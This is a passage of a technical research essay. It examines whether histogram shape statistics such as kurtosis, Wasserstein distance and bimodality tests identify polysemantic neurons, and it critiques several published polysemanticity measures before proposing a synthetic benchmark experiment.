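Kurtosis fails when firing rates differ between neurons. A noiseless neuron that responds to one on/off feature on 10% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. A neuron that responds equally to five independent features, each on 0.5% of inputs, has an excess kurtosis of 39. The rule that lower kurtosis means more features would wrongly rank the one-feature neuron as more polysemantic.

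Even when neurons have the same total firing rate, kurtosis barely distinguishes one feature from five. A neuron with one feature that is active on 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95, and a neuron with five features that are each active on 0.2% has 99. For rare on/off features with equal responses, kurtosis is close to 1 divided by the total firing rate, however many features make up that total, so it mostly measures how often the neuron responds to anything.

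The other statistics do no better on the first pair of neurons. Here each feature raises the pre-activation by 5, and both neurons have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Statistic | One feature, on 10% of inputs | Five features, on 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| WD | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Largest possible dip | 0.05 | 0.012 |

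If low kurtosis and high values of the other three statistics are supposed to indicate several features, all four statistics wrongly identify the monosemantic neuron as the polysemantic one.

Toy models give some reason to expect pairs like this one. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the most important features get their own dimensions, while less important ones share. Elhage and colleagues arranged five equally important features in two dimensions and varied how often one of them was present. When it became more common, the other features moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it. If real networks also represent common features with their own neurons and rare ones with shared neurons, monosemantic neurons will tend to have *low* kurtosis.

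### An exact distribution for two features

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024), a paper on monosemanticity and robustness, gives the exact distribution of a unit with two known features, x₁ and x₂, of the kind Elhage and colleagues use. The unit computes x₁ − x₂, as a single neuron does when the network places two features in opposite directions.

The distribution has a spike at zero with probability S², from the inputs where both features are absent. On either side, the density falls gradually from 1 − S near zero to S(1 − S) at the ends. The distribution has only one peak for any value of S, so the dip statistic is exactly zero.

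If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, we can compare this unit with one that carries x₁ alone:

| Statistic | x₁ only | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 2 |
| Peaks | 1 | 1 |
| Excess kurtosis | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Kurtosis halves, as the formula with N predicts. The bimodality coefficient is far above its threshold of 0.56 for the monosemantic unit and below a Gaussian's 0.33 for the polysemantic one. The coefficients differ because opposite signs cancel the skewness in the polysemantic unit.

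### Has anyone run the comparison?

A limited search of arXiv found no study that compares WD, kurtosis or tests for peaks with known feature counts, though several papers come close.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, reanalysed the toy-model results of Elhage and colleagues. They found that the number of dimensions per feature roughly followed the rate an optimal code would need. For other networks, they measured how quickly the eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix fall, which indicates how redundant the layer's code is. The shape of this eigenvalue spectrum describes how all the neurons vary together, so it can't be used to identify which of them are polysemantic.

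Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define a polysemanticity score for the units of a sparse autoencoder when the true features are known. A unit's score is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the closest feature's direction. They average this score over the units and prove that the lowest achievable average can't rise if you let the autoencoder use more active units or make larger errors.

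They then checked whether nine existing measures behave this way on autoencoders trained on Gemma, a family of language models whose true features are unknown. For one type of autoencoder, the measure based on a language model's explanations changed in the wrong direction in 89% of the pairs they compared, where chance would give 50%. The best measure did so in 35%. These failures don't prove that a measure is bad, because the proof concerns the lowest achievable score, which trained autoencoders may not reach. None of the nine measures uses the shape of a histogram.

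*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests benchmarks more directly by training autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and correlating each benchmark's score with how well the autoencoders recover those features. Nobody seems to have tested neurons' activation histograms this way.

### A test that would settle it

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) already provides a generator that can supply the data for such a test. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with firing rates from 0.05% to 40% and an average of 34 features present at once. Users can change the features' firing rates, strengths and correlations. The generator produces hundreds of thousands of inputs per second on a single graphics processor, so 10 million would take less than two minutes. It has no neurons, so the experimenter would have to add them.

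Before running anything, the experimenter needs to choose a ground truth, because the measures disagree. This table scores four neurons with no bias, assuming perpendicular feature directions of equal length:

| Responses | N | r | Mencattini and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 10 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Two of 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of 10, a hundred of 1 | 3.96 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

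The last neuron is by far the most polysemantic according to r, but Mencattini and colleagues' score is the same for it and the neuron with two equal responses. With a bias of −1, ReLU removes the last neuron's faint responses and its r becomes 1. Anyone running the test should therefore report results for several definitions of polysemanticity, including a count of responses above a stated threshold.

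The most important part of the design is to vary the number of features, their firing rate and the noise separately. In ordinary networks these properties may vary together, so a statistic that only measures how rarely features fire could appear to count them. The experimenter could, for example, build neurons with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 features, firing rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and four levels of noise. Building 100 neurons with randomly drawn responses for each of the 112 combinations would give 11,200 neurons.

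Some neurons should also respond to a mixture of common and rare features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows how to make the features' firing rates more or less unequal without changing the feature directions or the average number of features present. It assigns each feature a random rank and makes the feature's firing rate proportional to a power of that rank.

For each neuron, the experimenter would compute WD, MD, skewness, excess kurtosis, the bimodality coefficient, the dip and the number of Gaussian components, both before and after the nonlinear function. The results should include:

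- **Rank correlation** between each statistic and the number of features, across all neurons and within groups that share a firing rate and noise level. If kurtosis does well within groups and badly across them, it needs firing rates that a label-free method doesn't have. A plot is also necessary, because a statistic that rises and then falls can have a rank correlation near zero.
- **Detection error**, meaning the share of monosemantic neurons that a threshold wrongly flags and the share of polysemantic neurons that it misses. The experimenter should choose the threshold on some neurons and test it on others with different firing rates.

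Low error rates may still not be enough if one kind of neuron is rare. Suppose a threshold classifies 90% of each kind correctly, but only 5% of neurons are monosemantic. Out of 1,000 neurons, it correctly labels 45 of the 50 monosemantic ones but also labels 95 polysemantic ones as monosemantic, so only about a third of the neurons labeled monosemantic actually are.

Related features need a separate test. In SynthSAEBench, features can form trees in which, for example, "dog" and "bird" are both kinds of "animal" and never occur together. One neuron could respond to both, and another to two features from different trees that also never occur together. If the two pairs of features have the same firing rates and strengths, the neurons' histograms are identical, though only the second neuron is polysemantic.

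Constructed neurons can't show which combinations of properties training produces, so the experimenter should repeat the test on trained toy networks. Jermyn and colleagues' networks suit this well because changing the learning rate produced networks with the same error but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. The experimenter could set a threshold on one network and test it on the others.

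Any shape statistic would also have to outperform simpler ones, such as the firing rate. Jermyn and colleagues found that monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases and fired for most features. With about eight features present on each input, the polysemantic neurons must be active much more often, so the firing rate after ReLU might be enough to separate the two groups. Standardising the pre-activations removes this difference in bias.

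If a statistic failed on the constructed neurons but worked on the trained ones, that would suggest it detects differences in firing rate, bias or response strength that training tends to produce between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The statistic could then be a useful filter, but only for networks with the same differences.

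## Do they agree with measures based on concepts and examples in real networks?

The features of a real network are unknown, so researchers can only estimate how polysemantic its neurons are. They have based estimates on labelled concepts and on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, both of which provide information that a histogram of its activations leaves out. If WD, kurtosis or tests for peaks ranked neurons in the same order as these estimates, that would be some evidence that they track polysemanticity, but a different order could mean that either measure is wrong.

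### Comparing a neuron's values across labelled concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. It uses "neurons" for both the coordinates of the model's hidden state, as in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, and the units of the autoencoders. The two papers share three authors.

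They first listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept in a labelled dataset. They then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one list. For four parts of speech, the result was about 38% for Gemma and 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 units.

This count treats a unit the same way whether it responds to the concepts at one level or at several, so the team also compared whole distributions. Let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of a neuron's values for k concepts, and let M be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

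JSD = H(M) − [H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)] / k

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value drawn from the distribution is. If the concepts are equally common, the JSD is the number of bits of information that one value of the neuron gives about which concept is present. The most it could give is log₂ k bits, so the separability score is:

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

D is 0 if the neuron's values have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if each value reveals the concept. The table gives the average D over all the units:

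| Dataset | Concepts | Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder, 16,000 units | Autoencoder, 65,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

On the news topics, a unit with a score of 0.366 gives about 0.27 bits of the 2 needed to identify the topic, and a unit with a score of 0.709 gives about 1 bit. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders are more monosemantic than the model, and larger autoencoders more so than smaller ones.

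### Separable doesn't mean monosemantic

That conclusion depends on an unusual definition. The paper argues that a neuron may count as monosemantic even if several concepts activate it, as long as its activation distributions for those concepts are clearly separate. A neuron that responded to dice at one level and to poetry at another, with no overlap, would get a perfect score on a dataset with those two concepts, even though it is polysemantic by the usual definition.

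The score can even rank a polysemantic neuron above a monosemantic one. Here are the scores that the formula gives to neurons whose responses to different groups of concepts don't overlap:

| What the neuron's value distinguishes | 4 concepts | 14 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One concept from all the others | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Two concepts, at the same level, from all the others | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Every concept from every other | 1 | 1 |

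A perfect detector of one type of encyclopedia entry scores 0.31, lower than the average coordinate in Gemma, which scores 0.405. A neuron that detects two types at the same level scores higher than one that detects a single type, because its value gives more information about the type of entry.

The paper avoids this result only when all of a unit's activations come from texts with a single concept, in which case the unit automatically gets a score of 1. This rule helps a perfect detector in a sparse autoencoder, because most units there are exactly zero on most inputs. It rarely helps a coordinate of the hidden state, which is almost never exactly zero, even if the coordinate detects one concept just as well.

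The rule also gives a score of 1 to any unit active on only one text in the dataset, so some of the autoencoders' advantage could come from their sparse activations. To check, one could report how many units received an automatic 1 and repeat the comparison using only units active on at least, say, 100 texts.

The result also depends on the choice of labels. Determiners such as "the" are about equally common in news about sports and news about business, so a neuron that detects determiners would have nearly the same distribution for each topic and a D close to zero. Some Wasserstein neurons seem to be detectors of this kind. They would have a high WD and a low separability score on news topics, although each may respond to a single feature.

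Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether separability helps to remove a concept from a model. One of their methods multiplies each activation by 1 minus the probability that it came from the target concept, so it mostly suppresses values typical of that concept alone. When they applied this method to Gemma's hidden state on the news topics, accuracy fell 35 percentage points more for the target class than for the other classes. The difference was 60 points when they applied it to the larger autoencoder.

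Across datasets, models and autoencoders, the average separability score had a correlation of 0.77 with this difference in accuracy, averaged over four methods that partially suppress activations. But the correlation was still 0.66 when the team set whole units to zero, which can't take advantage of separate ranges. Much of the correlation may therefore have other causes, such as how easy the classes in each dataset are to tell apart. Each data point is also an average over a whole layer or autoencoder, so the result doesn't show that the score identifies the right neurons within a layer.

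### Clustering a neuron's strongest examples

Researchers can look for concepts without choosing them in advance by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and checking whether those inputs fall into groups. They have developed this approach mainly on image networks.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) grouped inputs by how the network processed them. They took the 100 images that most activated each neuron near the output of several ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each image, they estimated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation by multiplying its activation by the gradient (how much the upper neuron's activation would change if the lower one's changed slightly). They then sorted each upper neuron's lists of contributions into two clusters and treated each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron.

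To find polysemantic neurons and check the results, they used CLIP, a model trained on images with text, to turn the relevant part of each image into a vector. They then measured how well separated each neuron's clusters of vectors were by subtracting the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them. One neuron with well-separated clusters responded to lipstick and to boars. Another responded to white spots, both on dark round objects and on birds' wings, so it looks faceted rather than polysemantic.

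Clusters based on the lower neurons' contributions matched the visual differences better than clusters based on the activations of the neuron's whole layer, and almost as well as clusters made directly from the images with another vision model. A histogram doesn't show these contributions, since two different sets of lower neurons can produce the same activation. However, a network might also use two sets of lower neurons to detect one thing, such as a dog's head, which can face left or right.

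*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which has the same lead author, clusters the vectors of the example images themselves. With two clusters, its polysemanticity score is:

score = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the sums of the image vectors in each cluster. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

The score doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron responds to. If images of unrelated concepts had perpendicular vectors, a neuron with four equally common concepts among its examples could have two concepts in each cluster and score 1, the same as a neuron with two concepts. The score also doesn't account for the size of the clusters. If 29 examples are nearly identical and one is unrelated, the clustering will probably put the unrelated example in its own cluster, and the neuron will score as high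 as if its examples were split evenly.

More than 218 people, recruited through an online marketplace, judged sets of example images for the SemanticLens study. The computed measures of similarity, clarity and polysemanticity correlated with their judgements at above 0.74. This is good evidence that the method can rate images roughly as people do. But the participants judged examples that the method had selected, so the study couldn't reveal concepts missing from those examples.

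The measure also gives plausible results across networks. ResNet18, which has fewer neurons in the relevant layer than larger ResNets, had more polysemantic neurons. Penalising activations during training, which makes them sparser, reduced polysemanticity. Both results fit the view that features share neurons when a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

### An index that needs three kinds of evidence

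*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* combines clusters with labels and text. For each channel of a ResNet-50 (a neuron applied at every position in an image), it takes the 50 image patches that activate the channel most. It embeds them with CLIP and sorts them into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates them best. The index multiplies three scores:

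- **Separation (S)** compares each patch's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b. The score is the average of (b − a) divided by the larger of the two.
- **Class alignment (Q)** measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- **Distinctness (D)** compares each cluster's average vector with 1,602 text prompts. It is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best prompt, averaged over the clusters.

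Before multiplying the scores, the method compares each one with 20 values from randomised data and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A chance-level score becomes 0.5, so a channel with no structure gets an index of about 0.125.

A real channel had a higher index than a randomised one in about 98.7% of possible pairs in the last group of layers, and in 94% in the previous group. These percentages show that the strongest patches have more structure than randomised data, but this would also be true of a monosemantic channel that responds to several breeds of dog. Showing that the index detects polysemanticity would require comparing polysemantic channels with monosemantic ones.

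The randomisation for S also can't work as the paper describes it, because it rotates all the vectors together, which doesn't change any of the distances that S depends on. S should therefore be the same before and after rotation, apart from small differences caused by how the clustering algorithm starts, and its calibrated value should be close to 0.5 for every channel. Yet the paper reports that calibrated S alone perfectly separates real channels from randomised ones in the last group of layers. The experiments may have used a different randomisation from the one in the text.

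D has a different weakness, because it measures how clearly one prompt fits each cluster without comparing the clusters with each other. Two clusters of dog faces could therefore both score well. The prompts also express each of 267 concepts in six phrasings, so even a very clear cluster will have a small gap if its two closest prompts are phrasings of the same concept.

The ranking of channels depends heavily on details of the method. The ranking from 50 patches had a correlation of 0.21 with the ranking from 10 patches and only 0.42 with the ranking from 40, although those 40 patches should all be among the 50. Values of D computed with two different text encoders had a correlation of about 0.21 across 200 channels. No label-free statistic could agree closely with all these versions of the index, because the versions don't agree closely with each other.

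The paper also tries to confirm the clusters by editing images. In ten high-scoring channels, replacing the patch that activated the channel most with another from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 of the channel's typical range, while replacing it with a patch from another of the channel's clusters lowered the activation. The paper presents this as evidence that the clusters are real. But patches from the other cluster are also among the channel's 50 strongest, so if the channel responds to both kinds, either should activate it strongly. The activation may have fallen because patches from the other cluster fit the surrounding image less well.

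### What the strongest examples leave out

The paper on the index acknowledges that using only the patches with the strongest activations can miss polysemanticity at moderate activations. This would happen with the dice-and-poetry neuron. Of its 50 highest values in 100,000 tokens, about 10 would come from tokens with both concepts and about 40 from tokens with only poetry. None would come from the 990 tokens with only dice, because the neuron responds half as strongly to dice as to poetry. All 50 examples involve poetry, so a method that clusters them would probably find one concept.

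In larger samples, the top examples cover an even smaller part of the distribution. With 100 million tokens, the top 50 are one token in two million, and for a Gaussian neuron they all lie more than 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. They have almost no effect on WD, which can be high because of values that never appear among them. In several models, Wasserstein neurons depart from a Gaussian mostly on the negative side, at the opposite end of the distribution from the top examples.

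Researchers could reduce this problem by clustering examples from several parts of the activation range, including the most negative values. But the examples would then include ordinary tokens. Many moderate activations come from noise or from faint responses to many features, and the texts that produce them might form clusters unrelated to what the neuron detects.

### One word or two concepts?

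Text raises another difficulty because two examples can share a word but not a meaning, as with two senses of "bank". To separate the effects of words and meanings, Ait Hou and Hwa used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two senses, in sentences from a collection where people had labelled the sense of each word.

They recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the word in question and compared pairs of sentences under four conditions:

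| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

For each condition, they computed the average similarity between the two sets of activations. Their main measure is:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

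R is positive when sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. It was positive in every layer of all nine models. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word used in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms, which gives an R of 0.45.

High values of R in early layers aren't surprising, because a word starts out as the same vector whatever it means. Before any layer had processed the words, R was already between about 0.7 and 0.9. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so its vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't use the word "river", which settles the meaning. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and its R was lower than GPT-2's in every layer. But BERT's R never fell below 0.2, so left-to-right processing can't be the whole explanation.

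The team found the same problem in sparse autoencoders. Of the units active for a word with two senses, 18% to 36% responded about equally to both, depending on the model and layer. Making the GPT-2 autoencoder four times larger hardly changed this.

However, a unit that responds equally to two senses of a word doesn't necessarily detect that word. One autoencoder unit responded equally to two senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as encoding word form, but a unit active on nearly half of all inputs would respond equally to both senses of many words even if it were unrelated to those words.

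Stronger evidence comes from neurons selected without the sense labels. These "form detectors" respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67% of these neurons barely distinguished the word's two senses, and only 0.1% distinguished them sharply.

About 57% of the input pairs behind the "polysemantic" labels shared a word, but adjusting the score for form detectors removed the label from only 6.5% of flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and from 10.4% on average over all layers. The adjustment is deliberately conservative because it covers only the 50 best detectors for each word. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" can also respond to something unrelated, which makes it polysemantic even after the shared word is taken out. So the 57% figure doesn't mean that more than half of the flagged neurons are monosemantic.

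If a word counts as a feature, a neuron that tracks the word "bank" is monosemantic, but a ground truth based on text can still mislabel it. A method that embeds the neuron's strongest examples by meaning would probably put lenders and rivers in separate clusters and call the neuron polysemantic. Testing the neuron on "lender" and "riverside" can help show what it tracks. If it stays inactive on both, it is probably tracking the word.

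### Would the rankings agree?

The separability score is the easiest of these measures to compare with a histogram. If the concepts are equally common and cover all the texts, M in its formula is the neuron's pooled histogram. We can then compute H(M) without labels, but we need them for the other part of the formula, the average entropy within each concept.

Two neurons can have nearly the same WD but very different values of D. Suppose a neuron's pooled values are Gaussian. If the values have the same distribution for each of 14 concepts, D is 0. Suppose another neuron responds to the concepts at different levels, with two thirds of the variance between concepts and one third within them, and its pooled values form nearly the same Gaussian. Its D is about 0.45. WD is close to 0 in both cases.

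Where WD and D do agree, researchers have interpreted them in opposite ways. Suppose a neuron responds to two equally common concepts, and its values for each are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. As the two averages move apart, both statistics rise:

| Distance between the averages | Separability score | WD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.54 |

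Sawmya and colleagues would call the neurons near the bottom of this table the most entangled, while Fereidouni and colleagues would call them the most monosemantic. A strong positive correlation between WD and D in a real model would therefore show only that both detect separate levels, not whether those levels make a neuron polysemantic.

WD also rises more slowly. At a distance of 2, the neuron already separates the concepts fairly well, but its WD is the same as that of the randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B. A ranking by WD would miss many neurons that have clearly different distributions for different concepts.

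The measures differ in other ways that would affect any comparison:

| Measure | What it needs | Values it covers | Main cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability score | Inputs labelled by concept | All values on the labelled inputs | Labelling | Ranks a neuron with several distinct levels above a detector of one concept |
| Clusters of strongest examples | The inputs, and a model to embed them | The highest values | Embedding 30 to 50 examples per neuron | Misses concepts that activate the neuron less strongly |
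| Clusters of contributions from the layer below | The inputs, and access to the network's gradients | The highest values | A partial backward pass for each of 100 examples per neuron | Treats two ways of computing one concept as two concepts |
| WD, kurtosis and tests for peaks | Activations only | All values, with different weights | One pass over the text, plus a calculation per neuron | Confuse the number of concepts with their frequency, strength or grouping |

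None of these papers compares its measures with WD, kurtosis or a test for peaks. They use human judgements, randomised data or success in removing a concept for comparison. We can't compare the published results indirectly either, because they concern different kinds of unit. The example-based measures come from channels and neurons in image networks, the separability scores from hidden-state coordinates and autoencoder units, and most of the WD results from MLP neurons in language models.

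Anyone who already has activations on labelled texts could compare the measures directly with little extra work. They could compute D using the labels, then pool each neuron's activations without the labels and compute WD, kurtosis and the dip. They should also record each neuron's firing rate and test whether any correlation between D and the other measures remains among neurons with similar rates.
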